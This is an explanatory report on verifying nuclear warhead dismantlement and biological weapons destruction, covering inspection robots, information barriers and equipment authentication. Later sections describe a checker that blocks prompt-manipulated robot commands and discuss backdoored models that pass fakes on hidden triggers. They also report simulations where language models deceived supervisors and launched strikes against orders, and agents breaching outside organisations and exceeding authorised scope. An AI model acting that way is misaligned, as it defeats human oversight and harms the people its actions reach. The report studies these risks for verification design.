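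The Geiger check would flag some designs even if the host was honest. The simplified public warhead model that Lyu and colleagues used has 79 kilograms of depleted uranium around its core, which would set off the counter. Inspectors would need a more selective instrument for such designs, and probably another information barrier.

After the comparison, the pit has to stay under seal until a machine cuts it up. Once it is powder, nobody can tell which pit it came from, so the inspectors have to track the amount of plutonium instead. This is another conflict with secrecy, because an inspector who weighed the plutonium from ten pits could calculate the average amount in each.

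France and Germany rehearsed the dismantlement stage in an IPNDV exercise called NuDiVe, at the Jülich research centre in Germany in 2022. An international team monitored a mock dismantlement that it was not allowed to watch directly. The exercise suggested that inspectors could keep track of the material without seeing the secret parts. But it involved no real warhead, and the people playing the host had no arsenal to protect.

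Inspectors may also need to confirm that a storage site holds no nuclear weapons after the host has removed them. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research tried this in 2023 at a military site near Menzingen in Switzerland, and found that fairly simple procedures and radiation measurements could work. Confirming absence is easier than confirming a warhead because there is no warhead design to protect. If a reading is unclear, the host can often resolve it by opening the container.

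## Can a robot replace the human inspector?

People did the inspecting in the exercises at Jülich and Menzingen. At a real weapons site, the host would have to escort each inspector and worry about what they saw. Frank Dean's ROBIN, the 1982 idea from Sandia, was meant to avoid this by letting inspectors collect data inside a facility "without actually entering that facility", in Dean's words as quoted by Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Dean had in mind safeguards, the checks meant to keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, and a warhead plant holds far more secret information than the sites those checks cover.

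VERTIC applied the idea to warheads thirty years later, with US State Department funding. Its researchers planned to interview inspection experts and visit robotics centres. They observed that most of the parts already existed, since instruments could measure the mass or isotopes of plutonium in a closed container and software could analyse the readings. A robot could carry both into the plant and keep the classified data there. According to its timetable, VERTIC reported to the State Department in September 2013, asked for six more months of funding and archived the project in August 2014. The project page lists no findings, so it doesn't show whether the researchers thought such a robot would work.

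### How Princeton's robot finds a source

Princeton's inspector bot has the narrower job of finding neutron sources. Its detector is a plastic cylinder containing thin tubes lined with boron, which absorbs slow neutrons. The plastic slows and scatters neutrons, so the tubes nearest a source count more of them than those on the far side. Princeton has one version with three detectors and two with six.

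The robot can work out the direction of a source from a single measurement, without turning. Princeton's model gives the count in each detector as S = A + B cos(θ − θ₀), where θ is the direction the detector faces, θ₀ is the direction of the source, A is the average count, and B measures how uneven the counts are. Three detectors give three equations, which are enough to find A, B and θ₀.

Suppose the detectors face 0, 120 and 240 degrees and count 160, 100 and 40 neutrons. The average is 100, B is about 69, and the source lies at 30 degrees. Random variation in the counts makes this direction uncertain by about 7 degrees. If the robot were further away and counted only 16, 10 and 4 neutrons, it would calculate the same direction, but with an uncertainty of about 21 degrees.

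Princeton's search rule, a biased random walk, allows for bad readings. The robot moves partly at random but favours the direction of the stronger signal, then measures again. It wastes a few steps after a bad reading, but the readings improve as it gets closer to the source.

In 2022 Eric Lepowsky and colleagues published an experimental test and a computer model of the detector. They also estimated the average energy of the neutrons from the ratio of the front count to the back count, which depends on energy because the plastic stops slow neutrons more easily than fast ones. In his Princeton doctoral thesis, *Absent-Minded and Robotic Inspectors* (2024), Lepowsky took up the harder problem of finding a source in a room that already contains neutrons. Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory shows example routes from these searches but gives no success rates or search times, which makes the robot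 hard to compare with a person carrying a detector.

### Checking that nothing in a store has changed

In a store full of declared warheads, a robot that followed the strongest signal would end up beside one of them. For arms control, Princeton therefore proposes that the robot instead confirm that the neutron field in the store has not changed. If someone has removed or added a warhead, the neutron counts nearby should change.

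Small changes take time to detect. Suppose a robot counted 1,000 neutrons at one point in the store on its first visit, and the removal of a distant warhead has since lowered the true rate by 5 percent. The expected difference is 50 counts, but random variation alone would typically produce a difference of about 45. If the robot measured for 20 times as long on both visits, the expected difference would be a convincing 1,000 counts, against random variation of only about 200. A robot can stay in a radioactive room for hours more easily than a person can.

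Measuring for longer doesn't correct an error in the robot's position. Neutron counts fall roughly with the square of the distance from the source, so a robot meant to stop two metres from a warhead would count about 5 percent more neutrons if it stopped five centimetres too close. It would need to return to nearly the same point every time, or measure at enough points to calculate its position error.

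Even a perfect comparison would leave the host some ways to cheat. The host could replace a warhead with another neutron source of the same strength, such as californium-252, which the Princeton team uses in its tests. Californium's neutron output falls by 5 percent in about ten weeks, so the host would have to keep adjusting the source, which it could do if it had access to its own store. Weapons that rely on highly enriched uranium pose a different problem because they emit few neutrons. The robot's check would therefore work best between inspectors' visits, after they had confirmed the warheads by some other method and put seals on them.

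### Why the host would want a forgetful robot

According to Princeton's overview, the robot should not "learn" or "remember" its measurements and should report only a pass or a fail. A complete map of the neutron counts could show where the warheads stood and how strongly they radiated. Maps from several visits could show which warheads the host had moved. Human inspectors who saw such a map would remember at least some of it.

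In a 2008 exercise by the United States and Britain at the British weapons plant at Burghfield, a physicist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did by hand what an information barrier would do automatically, according to a joint history of the two countries' work published by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). They could accept this arrangement because a 1958 agreement lets them share classified information about nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States have no such agreement, and neither would be likely to trust the other's physicist not to pass on what they learned.

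However, a robot with no memory can't detect whether the field has changed unless someone has kept the earlier measurements. The two sides could store them at the site in a container that both have sealed, and load them into the robot only during a visit.

A failed test would also be hard to investigate. If the robot kept no readings, nobody could check afterwards whether a warhead was missing or the robot had stopped in the wrong place. The inspectors could only repeat the measurement, and if the test failed again, they would have to ask for the kind of access the robot was supposed to make unnecessary.

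### Sandia's robot and the metal seals

Civil inspections are an easier place to start, because the IAEA's inspectors are allowed to keep much more of what they see. Sandia has been developing Inspecta, an assistant for these inspectors that combines a phone app with Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot. The team interviewed eight experts, including former IAEA inspectors, about the most tedious and error-prone parts of the work, and chose checking seals as the first task.

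Inspectors put a metal seal on a container after measuring its contents. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they may not have to measure the contents again. The IAEA verifies about 15,000 of these seals a year, according to Shoman, Williams and colleagues in *Machine learning at the edge to improve in-field safeguards inspections*. For each seal, an inspector compares its number with a list, looks for signs of tampering and pulls on the wire. The agency also sends a sample of the seals to its headquarters, because nobody can fully verify this type on site.

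The robot was supposed to do most of this without help. *Inspecta 1.0* (Kakish, Williams and colleagues, 2023) lists the steps: explore the area, find a container, walk to it, find the seal, grasp it, read the number, send it to the app, and pull on the seal. A run counted as successful only if the robot completed every step. If each of the eight steps worked 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 66 percent of runs would succeed. At 99 percent for each step, about 92 percent would succeed, and people would still have to deal with more than 1,100 of the 15,000 seals.

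By October 2024, Spot could do the early steps in a simplified form. *Inspecta Technical Report* (Smartt, Elliott and colleagues, 2024) describes a demonstration in which the robot wandered at random until it found a drum with a printed marker on the outside, then walked to it and touched it with its arm. In a separate demonstration, software identified drums and seals in pictures from the arm's camera. The team had not yet combined the two, so the robot still needed the marker, which a real container would not have. The voice commands also ran on a computer in a nearby control room, but many nuclear sites forbid wireless connections.

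The unsolved step was reading the number on the seal. To do this, the robot has to hold its camera squarely in front of the seal, which means working out the angle at which the seal is hanging. Metal seals are small, round and evenly coloured, so the software has few visual features from which to judge that angle. Many depth cameras have errors about as large as the whole seal. Smartt and colleagues tried a different method, which compares a photograph with computer-generated views of the same object. It worked on a mustard bottle for which an exact computer model already existed, but early tests failed on a musician's effects pedal that a team member had scanned at home. They say that they had no fully working system for judging the angle of a seal. They give no success rate for the complete task, which the robot could not yet perform.

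The phone app was more developed. An inspector points the camera at a seal, and the app accepts the number only if it exactly matches one on the list and the software's confidence score is high enough. The app keeps the picture so a person can check it later. By 2024 it could also track which seal belonged on which container.

Checking for tampering matters more than reading the number, though. Someone who had opened and resealed a container would try to leave the right number in place, so the evidence of cheating would be in the metal or the wire. In 2024 the team still listed checking for tampering as future work. Until a machine can do that reliably, a robot that reads every number correctly saves the inspector time but cannot show whether the container has been opened.

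### The robots the IAEA has asked for

The IAEA has been interested in robots mainly for routine work. When it launched a robotics challenge in 2017, it noted that its inspectors often repeat the same measurement in places with high radiation or poor access. At spent fuel pools, for example, inspectors confirm that the fuel is there by checking for Cherenkov light, the blue glow it produces in the water. By 2024, according to Smartt and colleagues, the agency was going ahead with floating devices to view this glow.

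At a conference in July 2024, the IAEA named three possible jobs for four-legged robots: examining seals, counting containers and reading their numbers, and taking gamma-ray measurements of uranium cylinders in enrichment plants. Researchers at Princeton have suggested also using robots in enrichment plants to search for hidden points where an operator could feed in or draw off undeclared uranium.

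Spot has already worked in radioactive places. Smartt and colleagues mention that it carried a radiation detector at Chornobyl, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Sellafield trials robot swabbing tech* reports that it took contamination swabs in a trial at the Sellafield site in northern England. But Sellafield's own operator ran that trial and had no reason to deceive the robot.

A host that wanted to deceive Spot could exploit its known weaknesses, which include glass, mirrors, cables, small objects, holes and people walking about. Spot's simplest way of working, replaying a recorded route, also depends on printed markers placed around the building. The Sandia team wants Spot to follow an inspector who wears such a marker, and is studying how to stop someone else from taking control of the robot by wearing a copy.

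### What people notice

Sandia's team says that Inspecta should complement inspectors, not replace them. One reason is that inspectors do more than work through a checklist. Shoman and colleagues include generally watching a facility for discrepancies among inspectors' regular duties, and say that inspectors are under pressure to do more investigating in addition to auditing. An inspector sent to check seals may notice a new pipe or fresh concrete and ask what it is for, while a robot that only looks for drums and seals would miss it.

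Software may narrow this gap. The Sandia team tried a method that highlights parts of a scene matching a written description, and imagined sending a robot to look for "signs of malicious tampering". In 2024 they thought the method was probably not mature enough for that. Image software has improved a lot since then, but someone still has to think of the description in advance or teach the machine what a normal plant looks like. The host would also object to a robot that recorded everything in case it mattered later. A robot that keeps no record and reports only pass or fail reassures the host because it discards everything else it sees, but this also makes it poor at noticing the unexpected.

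Human inspectors can also learn by talking to staff at the site. When an American team visited Burghfield in 2002, playing inspectors from a foreign state, the British let them hold limited conversations with staff from key areas. The visitors asked searching questions, and according to the NNSA history, the answers built confidence without giving away any secrets. At the Pantex plant in 2006, the American hosts gave scripted answers instead, and the visitors at first wondered whether they were talking to real staff. A robot that reports only pass or fail gives inspectors even less information than a scripted answer.

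Conversation also helped with disputes. At Burghfield, at first minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust, but later the teams talked constructively and reached compromises. This is only modest evidence that inspectors have political value, because both sides were playing roles and their countries were close allies. Still, if two governments sent only machines to each other's plants, their weapons experts would lose one of their few regular occasions to meet.

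### The exercise that went sour

The best-known counterexample is the Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise of 2010–11, in which specialists from the same two countries, Britain and the United States, played two invented nuclear states. They negotiated for 18 months, then took apart a realistic mock-up warhead containing real fissile material and simulated explosives at Burghfield in November 2011. The inspectors surrounded the work area with cameras, seals, radiation detectors and panels that would show tampering, an arrangement called the "Room-within-a-Room".

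The teams lost confidence in each other over the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* summarises a 2016 review of the exercise by Danielle Hauck and Iain Russell of Los Alamos. The inspectors had not expected to explain why they wanted particular authentication checks, or why they accepted one device and rejected another. The host expected an equal say, partly because a badly handled check could make it look as if it had cheated when it had not. The inspectors found the host's requests "intrusive and controlling", and when they refused, the host began to doubt that they sincerely wanted to cooperate.

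These teams were allies with no real warheads at stake, so rivals might do much worse. The teams were arguing about who could test the machines and who had to give reasons. A robot inspector would not take offence, but it would be a bigger and more complicated machine for them to argue about. People would still have to negotiate which sensors it carried, which software it ran and what happened after a failed test.

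The robot would probably need several sensors. After years of joint measurements on warheads and their parts, the two countries found that no single technique could confirm all the properties a treaty might require. The host would also have to approve every motor and battery for use near high explosive, and the National Nuclear Security Administration describes the safety rules at weapons plants as exceptionally rigorous and hard to change.

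A robot is easiest to justify where people can't go or can't stay long. Some of the most useful tests fire neutrons at the warhead, and both countries restrict these tests in their weapons plants because the radiation would endanger staff. A robot could run such a test while inspectors and hosts waited together outside, where they could still question each other about the result.

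## How could rival states trust the machine itself?

If a robot measured a warhead while both teams waited outside, the inspectors would see only the result. Similarly, when Russian inspectors visited the United States in the early 2000s, their hosts would not let them examine classified weapon parts and showed them the green light on a radiation detector instead. One of the Russians said this proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, according to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*.

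The Americans owned the weapon, built the machine and controlled the room, so they could have made the light come on whatever the container held. An inspector therefore has to authenticate the equipment, just as the host has to certify it. But whoever handles the machine last could alter it after the other side has finished checking.

### The last pair of hands

*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls the host's certification of the equipment "a prime opportunity for tampering". The host has to make sure the equipment is safe near explosives and stores no secrets, which may mean opening it without the inspector there.

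New START gave the host country plenty of access to inspectors' equipment. Inspectors who supplied their own had to send it to the host 30 days before an inspection. The host could spend eight hours partly taking it apart, with an inspector present, and stored it between inspections. The inspectors then checked mainly that the detector responded to a test source, and did little to look for changes in its software. Both sides could accept this because the devices were simple neutron counters, which inspectors used mostly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. A machine that confirmed an object was a warhead would be more complicated, and the host would gain more by altering it.

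A robot would also change hands more often. *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck and Farrell, 2020) reports on workshops with Britain's nuclear regulator, where participants noted that a robot has to be safe during transport, cleaning and maintenance as well as at work. They were discussing accidents, but someone could also tamper with the robot at any of those times.

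Vavrek and colleagues propose that the inspector test the equipment before handing it to the host and again after getting it back. Each time, the inspector runs the detector through the same secret random sequence of settings, then compares the two sets of readings. Radioactive decay is random, so the readings never match exactly. The test divides the squared differences by the variation expected from chance, and a result near 1 means that chance alone could explain the differences.

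In a trial of 100 half-minute measurements, an untouched detector always stayed below the alarm level of 2. The researchers then altered the software to inflate readings only around the time of an inspection. With the altered software, 38 of 100 measurements set off the alarm, because the clock was among the settings chosen at random.

Software that misbehaved only in the presence of plutonium or weapons-grade uranium would have passed this test, because the researchers used radioactive caesium. They compare such software to the code in Volkswagen's emissions scandal, which made cars run cleanly when they were being tested. Inspectors could test with weapon materials instead, but those are much harder to bring along. The method may also be of limited use for an information barrier, which outputs so little data that there is not much to compare.

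### A box cheap enough to give away

The two sides can reduce the problem by agreeing on a simple design for the device. *The Hash Box* (Hughes, Boydston and colleagues, 2023) describes a British-American prototype whose only job is to show that nobody has altered an inspection photograph.

The box reads the camera's memory card and gives each file a hash, a short number that changes if anything in the file changes. It sorts these hashes, calculates a final hash from the whole list and displays it for both sides to write down. The host can then take the card away and remove any photograph that shows something secret. The host gives the inspector the remaining photographs and the hashes of the missing ones, and the inspector recalculates the final hash and compares it with the one written down. When the developers drew a red circle on a jacket lapel in one photograph, the two no longer matched.

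The parts cost about $100, so whoever supplies the box can give it to the other side after use. Tampering with the box might work once, but the evidence would end up in the other side's laboratory. The handover is easiest when the inspector supplies the box, because a box supplied by the host would go to the inspector after reading all the photographs, including the secret ones that were later removed.

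Hughes and colleagues also want the box to check its own software. If it only displayed a hash of its program, a cheat could store the correct hash in advance. They plan to add 32 switches that let the user set a number that changes the hash. There are about 4.3 billion settings, and storing every hash would take roughly a million times the chip's program memory. A cheat could still keep a clean copy of the program and calculate the hashes from that, since the real program fills only a quarter of the memory. The developers are considering filling the rest with random numbers, which would leave no room for a second copy.

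### Taking apart five of twenty

Another safeguard is to build more units than the inspection needs and take some apart. Suppose the host has had access to 20 supposedly identical units, and the inspector picks five at random to dismantle. If the host altered one unit, the inspector has a 75 percent chance (15 in 20) of missing it. If the host altered ten, the inspector would miss them all only if all five picks came from the ten unaltered units. The chance of that is 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 × 7/17 × 6/16, or about 1.6 percent.

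The 75 percent overstates the risk, because an altered unit helps the host only if someone uses it. If the inspector also picks the working unit at random from the remaining 15, a single altered unit escapes detection and gets used only 5 percent of the time. The host would do best by altering three. All three would escape about 40 percent of the time, and the inspector would then pick one of them in 3 cases out of 15, so the host would succeed about 8 percent of the time and be caught about 60 percent of the time. Its chance of passing two fakes in separate inspections, each with a fresh batch, would be below 1 percent.

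These odds hold only if the people who take a unit apart would recognise an alteration, and with modern chips they might not. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that nobody can currently fully inspect digital hardware with parts smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre.

Random selection also does not help find a flaw in the shared design. The flaw would be in all 20 units, so the inspector could take every one apart, find them identical and still miss it. The same is true of a flaw that a manufacturer put into every copy of a chip. To find such a flaw, the inspector has to understand the design, which is a good reason to keep the design small. It is also much easier to give up five $100 boxes for inspection than five walking robots.

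### A chip from the 1970s

Alexander Glaser, who helped devise the zero-knowledge test for warheads, collects old video games. That hobby led him to the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers and arcade machines. Kütt and Glaser (2019) used one to build an information barrier, which they describe in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*.

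One reason was that the 6502 is so limited that it would be very hard to hide a useful trick in it. The chip has 4,237 transistors, compared with millions in a processor from the early 1990s and billions in a current one. Enthusiasts have photographed it, worked out its whole circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. The other reason was that the chip's makers could hardly have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection more than 40 years later, on a machine that nobody had designed yet.

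The prototype is an Apple IIe computer with two added circuit boards and an ordinary gamma-ray detector. It counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the expected rate, sorts them into 12 energy bands, and compares the result with a stored measurement of a reference object. Kütt and Glaser used radioactive cobalt as the reference and cobalt with a little caesium as the fake. In 150 measurements of each, the device clearly separated the two. They had no plutonium, but the trial showed that the computer's old chip was fast enough. Princeton Engineering puts the cost of the design at about $250.

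Inspectors would still have to make sure that the chip was a real 6502. Factories still make the 6502, so a chip with the right name could be new. Kütt and Glaser planned to compare chips with the known circuit using high-resolution X-rays, or to confirm their age. The software, which is only about 4,000 bytes long, is another weak point. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* argues that old computers ease the problem without removing it, because someone still has to authenticate the stored program. Kütt and Glaser were considering punched cards, which people can read by eye. The analogue circuit that Kowitt and colleagues tested has no program to authenticate.

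A chip this slow could not steer a robot or recognise a container in a picture, but it might not need to. A modern robot could carry the old-fashioned box to the warhead, and the box alone could determine whether the warhead passes. The inspector would then need to check only that the robot had put the box in the right place. This check matters because a robot controlled by the host could hold the box up to the wrong container. Cameras and seals can help with the check.

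Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that nearly 30 years of work had not produced an information barrier that satisfied both sides at once. In 2024 Vavrek and colleagues still called authentication an open problem.

### Two halves and a steel plate

Like the Princeton device, Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) compares an object's gamma rays with a stored template. It keeps the part that handles secrets separate from the display. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes the original version.

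A "red" computer collects the secret data and makes the comparison, while a "black" computer runs the keypad and small screen. A steel plate about a centimetre thick separates them, and they communicate by light through pinholes in the plate. Once the measurement begins, they exchange only whole numbers from an agreed list. The black computer looks up the number it receives and displays the matching message, such as a pass. It never has the secret data, so a fault in it can't reveal them.

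In this version the host supplied the equipment, because Seager and colleagues ranked protecting secrets above reassuring the inspector. The inspector got several checks in return:

- The inspector enters a number of their choice, and each computer uses it to calculate a hash of its own software. The answers have to match those from an identical machine that the inspector trusts.
- A scanner examines the welded steel case for about ten minutes. It looks for holes and compares the random crystal pattern in the welds, which differs from case to case.
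- The host and the inspector each supply a secret random number. The red computer combines the two into a key and uses it to sign the template. Neither side can work out the key alone, so the host can't later replace the template with a measurement of a fake.

The two sides also have to store the template somewhere. A 1997 US Energy Department study suggested a store with two locks, so that neither side could open it alone (cited in Anderson, Beach and colleagues, *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement*, 2012).

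*Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes the newest version, which puts the two halves in separate cases and turns the circuit boards so that X-rays can show them clearly. According to *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots* (Glaser, Bodrova and Silver, 2026), the host and the inspector each provide complementary parts. Presumably the host would supply the red half and the inspector the black.

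That would only partly answer the Russian inspector. He would own the LED, but a rigged red half could send the number for "pass" every time, and his screen would display it. His confidence would still depend on the X-rays and the software check. The original TRIS also used ordinary commercial processors, which have too many transistors for anyone to trace.

### A checker that never sees the prompt

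Glaser, Bodrova and Silver apply the same kind of split to robots. A language model that controls a robot turns a person's typed request into motor commands. Developers train such models to be helpful, so a malicious user may be able to get the model to do something harmful.

Their "Asimov Box", named after Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, puts a checker between the model and the motors. The model sends its planned commands through a one-way link to the checker, which compares them with a set of rules and can change or block them. The checker receives only these commands and not the user's prompt, so a story that persuades the model can't work on the checker.

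The plan may not contain enough information for the checker to judge whether it is safe. In one demonstration, the robot Spot was asked to put "the metal cube" in a shipping container. There were two cubes, one aluminium and one uranium, and the robot could test them with a scale and a Geiger counter. If the checker is uncertain, it can order such a test, as long as the result might change its decision and is worth the effort. It lets a plan go ahead only if it finds it safe, and drops any plan it cannot verify.

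The method uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction. The checker keeps a list of possible interpretations long enough to include the right one, say, 90 percent of the time, and asks for help if the list is too long. But the 90 percent holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set up the checker, and a host that wanted to deceive the robot would present it with cases that don't. Glaser and colleagues' presentation describes a prototype and gives no success rate.

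In a dismantlement plant, a rule might forbid a robot to cut open a container with a broken seal. Both governments could read and agree on that rule, but they would still have to trust the checker that applied it. The techniques in the Asimov Box come from work on robots that plan with language models. If the checker is also a trained model, the inspector would have to authenticate it as well as the robot's model.

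### Why trained models are harder to check

A trained model stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, called weights. An inspector who examined one transistor a second could check a 6502 processor in about 70 minutes. Checking a billion weights at the same rate would take almost 32 years, and many models have more. The inspector would still learn little about how the model makes decisions, because no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "fail any container with a broken seal".

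Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with how inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles under the INF Treaty. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector, and experts on either side could check the measurement. No comparable test exists for an AI model. Researchers are developing methods to explain in human terms what the parts of a model do, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods don't yet give conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept.

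That leaves testing, which covers only a sample of the cases the model might be given. By the same arithmetic as for mine detectors, 3,000 random cases without a mistake would show with 95 percent confidence that the model fails on fewer than one in 1,000. This helps to rule out frequent accidental errors, but random tests could miss deliberate sabotage. Suppose someone trained the model to pass any container with a feature that appears in one test image in a billion. A million random tests would have only a 0.1 percent chance of including that feature, but the host could put it on every fake.

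A model may also behave differently once testing is over, much like the Volkswagen cars. Fujimoto and Benz count this among the risks of military AI. They cite simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which some of 12 language models deceived their supervisors without being told to and launched nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning didn't prevent this. These were role-playing exercises, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would disobey in a real plant.

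Real systems have also gone beyond their orders. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the company Hugging Face during a security test that was supposed to be isolated. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during wrongly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) describes a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

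None of these systems was inspecting weapons, and poorly isolated tests were part of the problem in the first two cases. But the developers could examine their own models as closely as they liked and still didn't prevent the break-ins. An inspector judging a rival's model would probably have less access.

It is easier to prove which model is running. The two sides could calculate a hash of the weights, as the Hash Box does for photographs, and check it at every inspection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also discuss chips with protected areas that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's data from the other. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

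Even with perfect chips, a matching hash shows only that the model in the plant is the one the two sides tested. If its developer had trained it to accept certain fakes, the hash would still match. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that AI evaluations are at too early a stage to verify many important properties, even if the problems of security and identity are solved.

They also raise the possibility of an AI system that both sides trust. It could examine all the secret information and report only a conclusion, which would make it a far more capable information barrier than TRIS. But they say this depends on favourable developments in AI. For now, it seems wiser to use trained models for jobs where someone can check the result, such as finding a container, and to leave the pass-or-fail decision to a circuit that people can inspect.

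### Who should run it?

| Operator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Its secrets and safety rules stay under its own control | It can rig the result |
| Inspector | The inspector knows how the machine was built | The host must open it, and may alter it |
| International body | Its findings are harder to dismiss as partisan | It may not see weapon secrets either |
| Two rival systems | Neither side has to rely on the other's machine | Someone has to settle disagreements |

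Weapons laboratories have tended to favour equipment supplied by the host. Anderson and colleagues, who reviewed the British programme, report that it assumed the host would supply all the equipment, if only to meet the host's safety standards. But in the zero-knowledge test the host also has to prepare the detector and carry out the measurement, and Peter Marleau of Sandia National Laboratories says in *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* that an inspector who loses that much control will find the result hard to trust.

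An American exercise in 1967 suggests that inspectors judge more accurately when they have more access. They had to tell 40 real nuclear weapons from 32 fakes. With the lowest level of access, they were right less than half the time, which is worse than if they had called every object real. With the highest level, they were right about 80 percent of the time. Anderson and colleagues note that detection methods have improved since then, but a host that runs the machine also decides how much the inspector sees.

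Host countries have occasionally let the other side bring its own instruments. In 1989 American scientists took a detector aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava and measured a missile's warhead for about 20 minutes. The Soviets let them keep the full gamma-ray spectrum, which is more than most later schemes would allow. In June 2022 Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States tried a more controlled version of this at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant. Brotz, Connolly and colleagues (2023) report in *2022 Data Authentication Demonstration* that one of the other three countries provided an electronic seal monitor, which the plant put through its own certification. Sandia, an American laboratory, had designed the device, so this was a less demanding test than equipment from a rival would be.

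Who inspects the machine may depend on how many states join the treaty. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. In treaties with more members, an institution carried out the inspections in 47.4 percent of cases. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states did, so they have more experience relying on machines.

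An international body would face the same secrecy problem. Under the Trilateral Initiative, the IAEA accepted that its inspectors could see only a pass or a fail, because the NPT's ban on spreading weapon designs applied to them too. The agency would therefore have to authenticate the sealed box, as any other inspector would. It would have less reason than a rival to cheat, but it might depend on the nuclear powers for the expertise to check the box.

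Each side could build its own machine, and an item would pass only if both machines accepted it. Suppose each machine wrongly accepts 5 percent of fake warheads. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.25 percent of fakes will get past both. If the machines are trained models, more fakes might get through, because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. If the host rigs its machine to accept everything, the inspector's machine will still catch 95 percent of fakes.

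Using two machines would cause more false alarms, because about 4 percent of real warheads would fail at least one of the two tests. An inspector could also rig its own machine to reject real warheads and make an honest host look guilty. A disagreement between the machines therefore could not count as a violation by itself, and the two sides would have to take a new measurement and hold talks. The host would still have to certify the inspector's machine before letting it near a warhead, so the inspector would need to check the machine again when the host returned it.

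## Can the destruction of biological material be proved, and what would AI add?

Inspectors can measure a warhead again if two machines disagree about it, but they often have nothing to measure again when they want to confirm that a state has destroyed a biological weapon. The weapon may have been a few hundred litres of liquid that someone treated with chemicals and poured away.

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Biological Weapons Convention has required its members to eliminate biological weapons since it came into force on 26 March 1975. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190 members, including two that joined in 2025. Article II gave members nine months to destroy their weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes.

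### What regrows and what laboratories may keep

Bacteria can regrow from a few survivors, whereas a state that gives up plutonium has to run a reactor and a chemical plant to replace it. A process that destroys all but one part in 100 million of a stock would reduce 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, to a useless 0.08 milligrams. The same process would reduce a billion bacteria to ten, but if they doubled once an hour, there would be more than a billion again after 27 hours.

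Laboratories also need dangerous organisms to develop vaccines and diagnose patients, so the convention has no list of forbidden organisms. Instead, its "general purpose criterion" prohibits anything relevant to the convention unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Richard Guthrie's report *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) explains this rule. It covers even organisms that nobody has discovered yet, but it requires inspectors to judge intentions. Even a sensor that always identified anthrax correctly could not show whether a flask of it was meant for a vaccine or a weapon.

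The same is true of equipment. Lucas Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because the machines that make a medicine can also make a weapon.

Small stocks are easy to lose as well as to hide. In July 2014, staff clearing out a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found six vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, which had been forgotten rather than deliberately hidden. By then, only two laboratories in the world, one in the United States and one in Russia, were supposed to have any.

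Even destroying every vial of some viruses would not be enough, because the data and tools needed to make them again would remain. In 2002 American researchers announced that they had built working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. According to RAND (2026), AI models have since designed entirely new viruses, although these infect only bacteria. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that the "weapon" may now be a workflow of data, design tools and DNA synthesis instead of an object.

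Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, are an exception. The convention covers them too, but they don't reproduce, so inspectors can treat them more like chemical weapons and measure how much is left in the waste.

### Ten survivors in a billion

Laboratories destroy living agents with heat, chemicals or radiation. Spores, the dormant form that anthrax and some other bacteria can take, withstand all three better than ordinary cells.

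Suppose a laboratory treats a billion spores with a process that kills all but one in 100 million, so that about ten survive. Staff then test 1 percent of the batch for growth. Each survivor has a 99 percent chance of being outside the sample, so there is about a 90 percent chance (0.99^10) that the sample contains none of the ten and the staff mistakenly record the batch as dead.

Even a larger sample, 5 percent of the batch, would miss all ten survivors about 60 percent of the time. Staff would have to test about 26 percent of the batch to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one spore had survived, a test of that size would miss it about 74 percent of the time.

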